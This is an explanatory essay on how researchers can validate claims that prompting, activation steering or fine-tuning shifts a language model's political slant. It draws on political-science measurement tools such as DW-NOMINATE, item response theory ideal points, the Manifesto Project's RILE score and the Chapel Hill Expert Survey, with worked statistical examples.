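# Validating political steering of language models against established ideology scales

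## Steering, slant and what validation means

Political steering is any deliberate attempt to shift the political slant of a language model's output, for example so that its essays on gun control read as more conservative. Researchers do it by instructing the model, changing its internal activations as it runs, or training it further on chosen text. Measuring the result is a separate problem. Political scientists have spent half a century placing legislators, judges, parties and voters on ideological scales and learning when to trust the scores. Steering researchers often rely on less evidence, typically an online quiz or a rating from a second language model. Whether that is enough depends on what they want to claim.

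### How a model produces text, and three ways to steer it

*Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution over the next word given the words so far. To generate text, software draws a word from the distribution (strictly a token, which can be a fragment of a word), appends it to the text and draws again. A political lean shows up as a shift in these probabilities. For example, after "Medicare for All would", a model may favour a continuation about coverage or one about taxes, and the rest of the paragraph tends to follow from that choice.

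To compute the odds, the model turns the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and each layer transforms them and passes the result to the next. The vector at any given point is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used repeatedly in steering experiments, has 32 layers and works with a vector of 4,096 numbers at each. Each layer also contains smaller units called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words and have their own activations.

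A simple tool called a linear probe can read political information from these vectors. To build one, researchers run labelled texts through the model, such as tweets by Republicans and Democrats, record the activation x for each, and fit weights θ so that the weighted sum θ·x predicts the label. If the probe also predicts the labels of new texts, θ marks a direction in activation space along which the label varies. The model may not rely on that direction when it writes, and testing whether it does requires intervening on the activations.

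The easiest way to steer a model is with a prompt. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) replaces the model's standing instructions with a persona of 70 to 250 words, written in the second person ("You believe..."). The twelve personas differ by axis, economic or social, and by intensity, from moderate to hardline. The model doesn't change, so a new conversation without the persona starts from the original baseline.

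To apply a steering vector during generation, software replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the model's weights do not change. It also cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that a vector that works on some inputs can have a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others. An average shift over many prompts may therefore hide prompts on which the output moved in the wrong direction.

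Fine-tuning trains the model further on new text and does change its weights, so the effect persists without an instruction in the prompt or a vector added to the model's activations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares all three methods on 50 behaviours. The choice of method matters less for measurement than one might expect, because the output is text in every case and someone has to decide what it shows.

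### Ideology, slant and the trouble with "bias"

Political scientists usually use "ideology" to mean a pattern of positions that go together, a looser sense than the everyday one of a creed. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this connection between positions "constraint" and defined it by how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes. These positions don't logically require one another. Converse thought the main sources of constraint were social, since people adopt positions in packages and often learn which ones go together without learning why. For example, the American temperance movement looked like a natural fit for the small-town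 Republican right by 1964, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

Constraint also comes in degrees. A legislator who insists on cutting taxes and balancing the budget will tend to oppose new welfare spending. A voter who supports that legislator because of the tax cuts may well want more welfare. Converse warned against assuming that the public's opinions line up the way politicians' do. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites foundational studies in which fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views. What "a conservative" thinks therefore depends at least on whether the conservative is a member of Congress or a voter, since voters' views are much less consistent.

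Defining ideology by pattern suits language models because it doesn't require inner conviction. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model has an ideology in the sense that the positions it expresses show regularities, just as scholars infer a legislator's ideology from votes. They add that a model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the question and the role it is given, so a model has many positions, one for each set of instructions. A score therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and a shift can be attributed to a steering vector only if those instructions stay the same.

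The same paper explains why political scientists avoid the word "bias". In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would then be the gap between an answer and neutrality, but there is no agreed definition of the neutral point. On the minimum wage, it might be the current law, the median voter's preference or the midpoint between the two parties' proposals, which are all different amounts. "Slant" means the political lean of a text or an answer as some reader or scale scores it, with no claim about belief or where the centre ought to be. Steering research can therefore show that a model moved to the right without defining the neutral point.

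### What makes a measurement valid

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, gave political science a shared vocabulary for discussing validation. They distinguish between a broad, contested idea, such as democracy, the specific definition a researcher adopts, and the indicator that produces the scores. A measurement is valid when its scores can meaningfully be read in terms of the specific definition. Whether that definition is a good one is a separate question. Researchers therefore have to define "more conservative" before testing whether steering produces it. It could mean favouring lower taxes, voting with Republicans, or talking the way Republicans talk, and a model could do any one of these without the others.

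Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. An indicator has content validity if it covers everything essential to the concept and nothing outside it. Several well-known measures of democracy fell short because their makers defined democracy by universal suffrage but counted only whether men could vote. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing. When O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 to place US senators on an ideological scale, its scores correlated highly with scores from campaign contributions and with DW-NOMINATE, the standard scores that political scientists estimate from roll-call votes.

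Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that a measure correlate only weakly with measures of other concepts. Voter turnout correlates only weakly with most indicators of democracy, so there is reason to treat it as a measure of participation instead. Predictive validity means that scores forecast what the concept should influence, as when a score based on a legislator's past votes predicts the next vote. Adcock and Collier discuss a related test, nomological validation, which assumes a well-established hypothesis is true and checks whether the new scores support it. Their example is the claim that democracies do not fight one another. Researchers find strong support for it when they grade democracy by degrees, but no statistically significant support when they use a yes-or-no measure, even though the two kinds of measure correlate strongly.

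That last case matters because researchers validating a measure look first for a high correlation. Two indicators can also agree because both reflect some third thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) already applies the convergent and discriminant tests to 56 AI benchmarks. Steering gives these tests a second use, since the intervention needs checking as well as the instrument. The intervention should change what it is meant to change and leave the rest alone, and it should have a larger effect than a placebo control, such as a random direction of the same length or further training on non-political text.

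### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers on political steering tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that the text now sounds more conservative. A stronger claim is that the model's positions have moved along a recognised scale. The strongest is that the model now answers as a real conservative would across issues. A weaker claim can be true even if the stronger ones are false.

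Steering can change how a model sounds without changing the position it takes. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress, and pushed the model along it while it completed 150 political prompts. On some prompts the position flipped. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a claim about more equitable coverage when pushed left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On "Repealing Obamacare would", both pushes produced opposition to repeal, but the leftward version attributed it to Harry Reid, the former Democratic Senate leader, while the rightward version cited the American Cancer Society and other medical bodies. Tam calls this register shifting. On the prompt about packing the Supreme Court, the completions also opposed the idea in both directions. A reader might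 hear a difference between the two versions, but both would correspond to the same roll-call vote.

Internal readings are no more reliable. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a companion study, measured where 84 prompts fell on the same partisan axis. The ordinary chat version of the model was consistently on the Republican side, even though the text it wrote was balanced. Most of the offset was a constant left over from the congressional tweets Tam had used to build the probe. Of the remainder that Tam could trace to particular features of the activations, the largest part came from a feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal phrasing, a format that was more common in Republican tweets. Tam then pushed the model along directions tied to policy content, such as anti-Biden rhetoric. The partisan score moved by the same amount in the chat model and in its predecessor without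 alignment training, as the arithmetic guarantees, but only the predecessor's text changed sides. A shift on a probe is therefore not enough to show even that steering changed how a model sounds.

Readers' ratings are enough to show that a steered model's text sounds more conservative, as long as the readers don't know which texts come from that model and a placebo does not produce the same ratings. A language model can stand in for the readers once someone has checked its ratings against theirs. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) did this in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* for essays on nine policy issues. Ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated a sample on a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal, and GPT-4o rated the same essays. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation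 of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o then rated the remaining essays.

The 0.91 figure shows that GPT-4o rates political slant roughly as people do. It doesn't show where a steered essay would fall relative to Susan Collins or Elizabeth Warren, because neither of them is placed on the seven-point scale. Kim and colleagues used a recognised scale, DW-NOMINATE, to find their steering direction, but they didn't use it to measure the effect of steering.

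To show that steering moves a model along a recognised scale, researchers have to give the model the same items that place the human actors and estimate its position together with theirs, before and after steering. Aldahoul and colleagues had 43 models vote on bills that Congress had voted on and answer questions from a large election survey, so that they could compare the models with legislators and voters. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' votes with those of parliamentary parties and plots the models and parties in the space of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which country experts place European parties. Both designs could be used on a steered model with little change. The test should use items that played no part in building the intervention, because agreement on items that did would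 be weak evidence.

Even a clean move along such a scale would not show that a model answers like a real conservative. A scale score is a kind of average, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that apparently moderate models give strongly partisan answers that cancel out, liberal on one topic and conservative on another. A steered model could likewise earn a conservative score by giving extreme answers on immigration while its other answers stay the same. Supporting the claim requires evidence of constraint, meaning that the model's answers on different issues are related in the way they are among conservative people, including on issues where conservatives disagree with each other. A model that took the conservative side every time would be a poor match for most voters who call themselves conservative, because it would be more consistent than they are.

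There is a formal version of this requirement. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the answer to question i as

X<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

where ξ is the underlying trait, a<sub>i</sub> a baseline for the question, λ<sub>i</sub> the strength with which the question reflects the trait, and ε<sub>i</sub> noise. Scores are comparable between groups only if people in each group with the same ξ give the same distribution of answers, a property called measurement invariance. Test makers estimate the a's and λ's from human answers. If those values differ for language models, the test still returns a number, but the number has lost its meaning. The authors compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: nobody would read a zero as a death.

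How to interpret discriminant evidence also depends on the claim. Tam's leftward and rightward steering produced similar recommendations for cars and home energy, but the advice on where to move changed from Austin and Portland under leftward steering to Oklahoma City and Tulsa under rightward steering. That change is an unintended side effect if the goal was only to shift policy positions. It may be a success if the goal was to imitate a conservative, provided that conservatives do give such advice, which a survey could check.

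Online quizzes are the other common instrument, especially the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to study models in 14 languages while acknowledging its limitations, and *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) builds steering vectors from its statements. A changed score shows that the slant of the model's answers has changed as measured by that quiz, but stronger conclusions are hard to support. The scoring formula is not public, so nobody can work out how much each answer counts or put a senator's votes on the same axes. Also, as Tam points out in *The Neutral Mask*, a forced choice cannot distinguish a model that leans liberal from one whose default answers merely coincide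 with liberal ones on those questions. Sühr and colleagues describe the opposite problem in personality tests, where a model that always gives the same answer can appear balanced because some questions are reverse-scored.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report the most damaging result for steering studies in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. The scores moved significantly in most cases, and about as often after neutral text as after political text. A second quiz, 8 Values, gave similar results. So if a model's Compass score drifts right after fine-tuning on conservative editorials, the drift alone doesn't show that their political content caused it.

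In defence of the Compass, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Rozado in which models lean the same way on a range of questionnaires, and takes this as a sign that the Compass captures something broader. This convergent evidence should count for something, but questionnaires of this type mostly share a forced-choice format, and we would also expect them to agree if the format were partly causing the lean. The same paper says its results should be read as positions on the Compass and not as unconstrained political reasoning. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied the phrasing, language and answer format of the quiz across 300 configurations and found that these choices strongly affect where a model lands. Chatterjee also gave models political roles and tested them on other tasks. The roles had measurable effects, but these depended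 on the task and the dataset, and a model's quadrant on the Compass did not reliably predict them.

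## How ideal-point models turn votes into positions

Researchers use ideal-point models to estimate people's positions from their answers. They also estimate how much each answer counts from the same data, whereas the makers of an online quiz decide that in advance. Political scientists built these models for legislators, who cast hundreds of recorded votes in each two-year Congress, and later applied them to judges, UN delegations and survey respondents.

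### The spatial model of voting

Suppose policies lie along a line from left to right. Every legislator has a favourite spot on the line, called the ideal point, and in any vote prefers the option closer to it. If current law sits at −0.2 and a bill would move it to 0.6, a legislator at the midpoint, 0.2, is indifferent. Legislators to the right of this midpoint, called the cut-point, should vote for the bill, and those to the left should vote against it.

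Researchers can place legislators on a scale without knowing beforehand where any of them stand. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, compare this to redrawing a map of the United States from a table of driving distances between cities. The share of votes on which two legislators disagree works like a distance. In the Senate of 1967–68, the two Alabama Democrats, Sparkman and Hill, took opposite sides about 10% of the time, while Hill and Gruening, a Democrat from Alaska, did so 47% of the time. A map that fits all such distances puts Hill near Sparkman and far from Gruening. Researchers label the scale "liberal to conservative" after seeing where the legislators fall on it.

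Clinton (2012), in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics*, notes that a legislator's ideal point may reflect the legislator's own views, the constituency's, or any mixture of things that lead the legislator to prefer a policy.

### The two-parameter formula

Legislators near a cut-point often vote the "wrong" way, so the model needs some random error. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that a legislator's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between a policy and the ideal point. Call the ideal point θ (no relation to the probe weights θ in the previous section), the more conservative option C and the more liberal one L. Before any error, the advantage of the conservative option is

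(θ − L)² − (θ − C)² = 2(C − L) × (θ − (C + L)/2)

The θ² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in θ that crosses zero at the midpoint. Adding random error turns this advantage into a probability:

P(conservative vote) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here b, the item's "difficulty", is the midpoint between the two options, where a legislator is equally likely to vote either way. The "discrimination", a, measures how sharply the vote separates left-wing from right-wing legislators. It is larger when the options are far apart and smaller when the voting is noisy. With a = 2 and b = 0, a legislator at θ = 1 casts the conservative vote 88% of the time and one at θ = −1 does so 12% of the time. With a = 0.5 the figures are 62% and 38%, so the vote is much weaker evidence of who is conservative.

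Educational testers use the same formula under the name item response theory (IRT), where θ is a student's ability and b is the difficulty of an exam question. Clinton and colleagues mainly use the normal curve instead of the logistic, which makes little difference after rescaling. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* applies the formula to justices, who become more likely to vote conservatively as a case's b moves left. The items can also come from free text. In *Semantic Scaling*, Burnham (2023) had a language model label the stances in people's documents and then fitted a two-parameter model to the counts.

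Everything on the right-hand side of the formula has to be estimated. For the 105th Senate, with 100 members and 534 non-unanimous votes, that means 1,168 quantities: one θ per senator, and an a and a b per vote. Ordinary regression would give the a's and b's if the positions were known, or the positions if the a's and b's were known. Clinton and colleagues' procedure alternates between these two steps many thousands of times and produces a range of plausible values for each quantity.

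### NOMINATE and its relatives

NOMINATE, short for Nominal Three-Step Estimation, is the older method, which Poole and Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It rests on the same spatial picture but a different utility function. Clinton and Jackman (2009), in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, write its one-dimensional form as

P(yea) = logistic(β[exp(−w(θ − Y)²/2) − exp(−w(θ − N)²/2)])

where Y and N are the positions of the yea and nay options, and β and w are scaling parameters. Each exponential is a bell curve centred on the legislator's ideal point. Near that point the bell curve and the squared distance behave almost identically. Further out, the squared penalty keeps growing, whereas the bell curve flattens, so a legislator far from both options hardly cares which one wins. An odd vote by someone at the extreme therefore tends to move a NOMINATE score less than an IRT score. The error terms differ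 too (W-NOMINATE assumes extreme-value errors, which produce the logistic curve), but Clinton and Jackman regard the utility function as the more fundamental difference.

In practice the methods usually agree. For the 106th House, Clinton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between W-NOMINATE scores and their own. The scores differed at the liberal end, partly because W-NOMINATE drops votes on which fewer than 2.5% of members were on the losing side. Those lopsided votes help separate the most liberal Democrats from the rest.

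W-NOMINATE scales one Congress at a time, so a score of 0.4 in one Congress isn't comparable with 0.4 in another. DW-NOMINATE (the D stands for "dynamic" and the W for "weighted") pools many Congresses and uses members who served in several of them to link the scales. To do this, it requires each legislator's position to stay fixed or move in a straight line over their entire career.

### Scale, direction and rotation

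Votes reveal only relative positions. If every legislator and every bill shifted five units to the right, nobody would vote differently. Researchers therefore have to set the scale themselves, a step known as identification. In one dimension this takes two restrictions. They can fix Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at +1. Or they can set the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, but then they must also choose which end is the right, because the mirror image fits the votes equally well. W-NOMINATE keeps scores between −1 and 1. In two dimensions the whole map can also rotate, so researchers have to fix the positions of three legislators.

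A steering shift of 0.3 means little unless the reader knows the scale. Comparing the shift with the distance between known people is more informative. For example, a steered model might end up next to Susan Collins, who according to Clinton and colleagues had a 98% chance of being the median member of the 106th Senate.

### Placing a language model among legislators

One way to place a language model on this scale is to estimate its position jointly with the legislators'. Aldahoul and colleagues did this for 43 models and 1,327 members of Congress, using votes on 1,221 bills. The other way is to estimate the bill parameters a and b from the legislators alone, hold them fixed, and find the position θ that makes the language model's answers most likely.

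The second route is safer for comparing a model before and after steering, as a study of a party switch shows. Senator James Jeffords left the Republicans in May 2001, and Clinton and colleagues estimated every senator's position before and after. Because the bills differed between the two periods, the votes would have looked the same whether all the senators had moved right by the same amount or the bills had moved left. They could therefore measure only movement relative to other senators. They mention that one could either find bills with identical positions in both periods or assume that certain legislators stayed put. Both are hard to justify in the Senate but easy to arrange in steering research, because researchers can ask the model the same questions twice and steering cannot change the recorded human votes.

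Estimating the original and steered models in two separate joint runs would lose this advantage. Replacing the original model's answers with the steered model's changes the average, the spread and the estimated a's and b's, so the two scores are on slightly different scales. Including both versions as separate rows in a single run puts them on the same scale, but the models' answers still influence the item estimates. That influence should be small with 43 models among 1,327 legislators, but with 100 senators and several hundred steered variants, the scale would largely describe language models rather than humans. If many variants respond erratically to abortion bills, joint estimation will also tend to lower a for those bills, so the evidence of erratic behaviour will count for less.

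Using fixed items avoids these problems, but it assumes measurement invariance between legislators and language models without testing it. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, avoid the assumption by calibrating 105 items on six language models instead of humans. They use a liberal fine-tune, a conservative fine-tune and an untouched version from each of two model families. Their scale can show whether a model answers more like the conservative fine-tunes, but not whether it answers like a conservative person. The 630 responses they count for each item are 105 repetitions from each of the six models, and repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for separate respondents.

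### Five votes, worked through

A score can hide which items a model answered conservatively. Suppose a test has five items, with a fixed at 2 and b fixed at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The first might be a modest tax cut that even many moderate liberals accept, and the last the abolition of the income tax. If the unsteered model gives one conservative answer, the most likely θ is the one at which the five probabilities of a conservative answer add up to 1, about −0.96, whichever item it was. If the model gives three conservative answers after steering, the most likely θ rises to about 0.30.

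It makes no difference which three. If y is 1 for a conservative answer and 0 otherwise, the likelihood of a set of answers is

exp(aθΣy − aΣyb) / Π(1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

Only the first term connects θ to the answers, and it contains nothing but their total, Σy. When the a's are equal, any three conservative answers therefore give the same estimate. (When they differ, the estimate depends on the a-weighted total.)

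| Item (b) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a conservative answer at θ = 0.295 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Three easiest items | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Three hardest items | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A model that takes the conservative side on the three easiest items behaves as the formula predicts, and this pattern has a probability of about 24%. A model that opposes the modest tax cut but supports abolishing the income tax gets the same score, though its pattern has a probability of about 0.06%. The ratio of the two probabilities is e<sup>2 × (1.5 − (−1.5))</sup> = e<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. A rise in θ therefore doesn't show that the model has acquired a coherent conservative ideology.

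Person-fit statistics are designed to catch the second pattern. A common one, l<sub>z</sub>, takes the log-likelihood of the observed answers, subtracts the value expected at that θ and divides by the standard deviation. It is about 1.0 for the first pattern and −4.4 for the second. A strongly negative value means the answers are too improbable for someone at the estimated position. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be random answering, a second political dimension, or items that measure something different in the language model than in people. Real people also give misfitting answers, so the best benchmark is the range of l<sub>z</sub> among humans with similar scores. In practice, five items are far too few for either the position estimates or the fit statistic. The standard errors of the two estimates are about 0.63 and 0.55, so even the jump from −0.96 to 0.30 could be noise.

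Positions at the ends of the scale are also hard to estimate. If steering makes the model choose the conservative side every time, the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. Bayesian methods still return a number, but how far right it lies depends heavily on the researcher's prior. When an intervention is strong enough to produce unanimous answers, researchers therefore need harder items to measure how far it moved the model.

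### What votes leave out

The formula attributes every vote to how far the legislator is from each of two policies. However, party leaders can pressure members into voting for the more distant one. Clinton writes the result as x* = x + p, the true ideal point plus the pressure, and the votes alone can't separate the two. When members of each party face the same pressure, the parties look further apart than their members really are. Language models don't face this pressure, but researchers score them using a's and b's estimated from the votes of legislators who did.

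A legislator's role also affects their estimated position. When Jeffords's switch gave Democrats control of the Senate, their leader Tom Daschle became majority leader and moved from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st, a bigger change in rank than Jeffords's own. Clinton and colleagues suggest that majority leaders moderate their positions. Procedure may also explain the shift, since Clinton cites work by Roberts showing that majority leaders sometimes vote with the other side on purpose so that they can offer a further motion if their own side loses.

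Legislators also don't vote on a random sample of policies, because those who control the agenda can keep a bill from reaching a vote. Clinton simulated 51 legislators with known positions under several agenda rules, including one in which an agenda setter makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to the median member. Under that rule, no vote divides the members between the setter and the median. When voting was nearly free of error, the estimates bunched those members together but still had a 0.96 correlation with the true positions. With more voting error the bunching faded, because errors near the cut-points provide information about distance. Perfect voting would reveal only the order of the legislators. A steering test that used only the most partisan bills would have a similar weakness, since bills that all divide people at the same point don't separate moderate conservatives from hardliners.

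Standard ideal-point models treat abstentions as random. In Clinton's extreme example, a legislator who turns up only for party-line votes looks like an extremist. Abstention is rare enough in Congress to be mostly harmless, but language models often decline political questions, and steering might change which ones they decline. A language model could then appear to move right only because it answered a different set of items. Wachter and colleagues model refusals first and then estimate the slant of the remaining answers, and steering studies could do the same.

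The hardest cases for these models are extremists who vote with their opponents. Lewis (2026) examines four left-wing Democrats first elected to the House in 2018 in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*. They were the only Democrats to vote against an emergency funding bill for the border, which nearly every Republican also opposed. NOMINATE can only treat such a vote as conservative. Moving the four to the right greatly improves the model's fit on the few votes they cast against their party and barely worsens it on the many they cast with it. NOMINATE ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez 29th among the 58 first-term Democrats with a score, near the middle of the group.

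Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, extended the standard model to allow for protest votes, in which majority-party members vote against bills they prefer to the status quo. Protest votes make up only about 1% to 3% of votes, according to Harris Public Policy's *Why Roll Call Votes Don't Always Reveal What Lawmakers Believe* (2026). Even so, standard models rank the members of the "Squad", the progressive group around Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House, while the adjusted model ranks them as six of the seven most liberal. Fowler and Lewis still expect the consequences for most research to be modest.

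Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, point out that standard models assume monotonic responses, meaning that the chance of a given answer only rises or only falls along the scale. This assumption fails when both extremes reject a compromise for opposite reasons, so they propose a model that allows for such votes. If leftward steering makes a language model reject a public health insurance option in favour of full nationalisation, a fixed-item score could record a move to the right. Researchers can at least ask a language model for its reasons, which a legislator's voting record doesn't include.

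### The dispute over DW-NOMINATE

Some critics think these gaps are too large for the scores to count as measures of ideology. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* objects that pressure from leaders, pressure from constituents and agenda-setting can all produce the same voting patterns. O'Hagan and Schein describe a related complaint, that the statistical model's assumptions supply a meaning of their own, only less openly, even though such methods are said to let the data speak for themselves. Caughey and Schickler (2016), in *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology*, call the scores a boon to research on Congress but argue that the dimensions don't necessarily keep the same ideological content over time. In the 1920s, for instance, party lines did not match the main ideological debates.

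McCarty (2016), in *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE*, accepts many of the criticisms but thinks that critics overstate their practical importance and that using the scores correctly answers nearly all of them. McCarty claims only that the scores capture "ideo-lite", which is thinner than the ideologies of a theory seminar but more than party membership. As evidence, McCarty notes that the scores explain differences among Republicans in votes on measures that a Republican administration had proposed, which party labels alone could not explain.

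This defence seems good enough for steering research, provided that researchers interpret the scores as modestly as McCarty does. If a steered model's score is close to Collins's and its answers fit the scale, that is evidence that it would vote roughly as she does on bills like those in the test. The score doesn't show whether the model would share her reasons, or her views on matters that never reached the floor.

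Caughey and Schickler argue that DW-NOMINATE handles rapid or reversible change badly because it assumes that a legislator's position moves in a straight line over a career. They think a more flexible IRT model fits the Southern Democrats of the New Deal era better. McCarty agrees that some legislators have changed position in important ways, but objects that the flexible model depends on a parameter that the data can't determine and whose value Caughey and Schickler don't report. Steering changes a language model abruptly, and researchers can reverse it at will. They can avoid both DW-NOMINATE's and the IRT model's assumptions about change over time by treating the original and steered language models as two separate legislators who vote on the same bills.

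## Expert-coded scales for political text

Ideal-point models need votes or survey answers, but steering mostly changes the prose a model writes. Political scientists who study parties face a similar problem outside the United States, where party discipline is often so tight that votes provide little information about individual legislators. They instead measure what parties write, especially election manifestos. The same scales can score a language model's essays, but the scores depend heavily on the formula and on who codes the text.

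### The Manifesto Project and RILE

*Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) describes how texts are coded in the largest collection, the Manifesto Project, which by 2011 covered more than 3,000 manifestos from over 650 parties. A trained coder splits each manifesto into quasi-sentences, each expressing a single policy proposition. For example, a New Zealand manifesto's sentence "National supports a policy of full employment and the dignity of labour" contains two. The coder then follows written rules to assign each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories. The Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025) defines the categories. Category 101, for instance, covers favourable mentions of countries with which the manifesto's country has a special relationship, such as former colonies in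 British manifestos.

The project's right-left score, RILE, uses 26 of these categories. Thirteen count as right, including free enterprise, law and order, traditional morality and limits on the welfare state. Thirteen count as left, including market regulation, nationalisation, peace and welfare expansion. If R and L are the numbers of right and left quasi-sentences and N is the total, including those that fit no category, then

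RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N

RILE scores can in theory run from −100 to 100, but almost all manifestos fall between −50 and 50. Some category assignments are surprising, such as counting praise for freedom and human rights as right and praise for democracy as left. Environmental protection and multiculturalism count as neither, so a language model's essays could become much greener without changing their RILE score.

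The formula divides by N because of "saliency theory", which holds that parties rarely take opposite sides on an issue and instead compete by talking more about the issues on which voters trust them. On this view, what a party leaves out is also informative. Lowe and colleagues object that dividing by N confuses a party's position with how much it talks about the subject. A 200-sentence manifesto with 100 right sentences and no left ones scores 50. If the party adds 50 neutral sentences and changes nothing else, the score drops to 40.

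Their alternative compares right and left sentences only with each other:

log ratio = log((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5))

The logarithm is natural, and the added halves keep the score finite when one side has no sentences. The following example shows how much the choice of formula can matter.

| | Right | Left | Other | RILE | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 10 | 20 | 70 | −10 | −0.67 |
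| Second text | 20 | 40 | 40 | −20 | −0.68 |

Suppose the first text comes from an unsteered model and the second from the same model after leftward steering. The model still makes two left-wing points for every right-wing one. Its RILE score has doubled because it argues more and spends fewer sentences on background and caveats, but the change could be mistaken for successful steering. Any intervention that makes a left-leaning model more opinionated will have this effect on RILE, even if it has no political content. One that makes the model more cautious will pull RILE towards zero.

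Lowe and colleagues measure the amount of argument separately, as log((R + L + 1) / N). In the example it rises from −1.17 to −0.49. Reporting this number alongside the log ratio would show whether steering changed the balance of the argument, the amount or both. Saliency theory is also a weaker defence of RILE here, because a model told to write about gun control didn't choose the topic, whereas a party chooses what to put in its manifesto. RILE makes more sense for open-ended prompts, such as one asking what the next government should do first.

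A simpler ratio, (R − L) / (R + L), would also stay at −0.33 in the example. However, it reaches its limit when one side has no sentences, so a text with five left sentences and no right ones gets the same score as a text with 500 left sentences and no right ones. The log ratio gives these texts −2.4 and −6.9. This distinction is useful for strong steering, which may well remove one side of the argument.

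Estimating the log ratio precisely takes more text than a handful of short essays. Its standard error is roughly the square root of 1/(R + 0.5) + 1/(L + 0.5), which is 0.38 for the first text. The 95% interval is about −1.41 to 0.07, so the first text is not clearly left of an even balance, even though it has twice as many left sentences as right ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from that two-to-one balance to an even one, a researcher would need about 140 left or right sentences from the model before steering and another 140 after. This calculation assumes that sentences are independent, but sentences from the same essay are not, so the researcher would probably need more.

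### How far human coders agree

Trained coders make many mistakes, and nearly every manifesto in the project has had only one coder. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) had trained coders recode sample manifestos, then compared the coders' choices with each other and with the published codes. They call misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and recommend a much simpler coding scheme.

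Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, convert the agreement figures from that experiment into F1 scores, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between two people is 0.66 when they sort sentences into right, left and other, and 0.61 for GAL-TAN, the cultural dimension that runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. These scores come from only about 1,700 English-language text units, but Golub and Padó know of no other reliability study of the project that allows this comparison.

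Expert surveys collect ratings of whole parties instead of coding sentences. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) asks political scientists who specialise in a country to place its parties on numbered scales. On the general left-right scale, 0 is the extreme left and 10 is the extreme right. Other questions cover economic policy, GAL-TAN, European integration and particular issues. The survey's organisers then average the experts' answers for each party.

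The experts can use anything they know about a party, including its record in office and its leaders' speeches. This protects the scores from an unrepresentative manifesto, but a steered model has no comparable record, so experts can't place its essay in quite the same way. CHES is more useful for choosing reference points. If coders rate the essay together with passages by parties that have CHES scores, researchers can see which parties it falls between. (Comparing scores from different countries raises further problems.)

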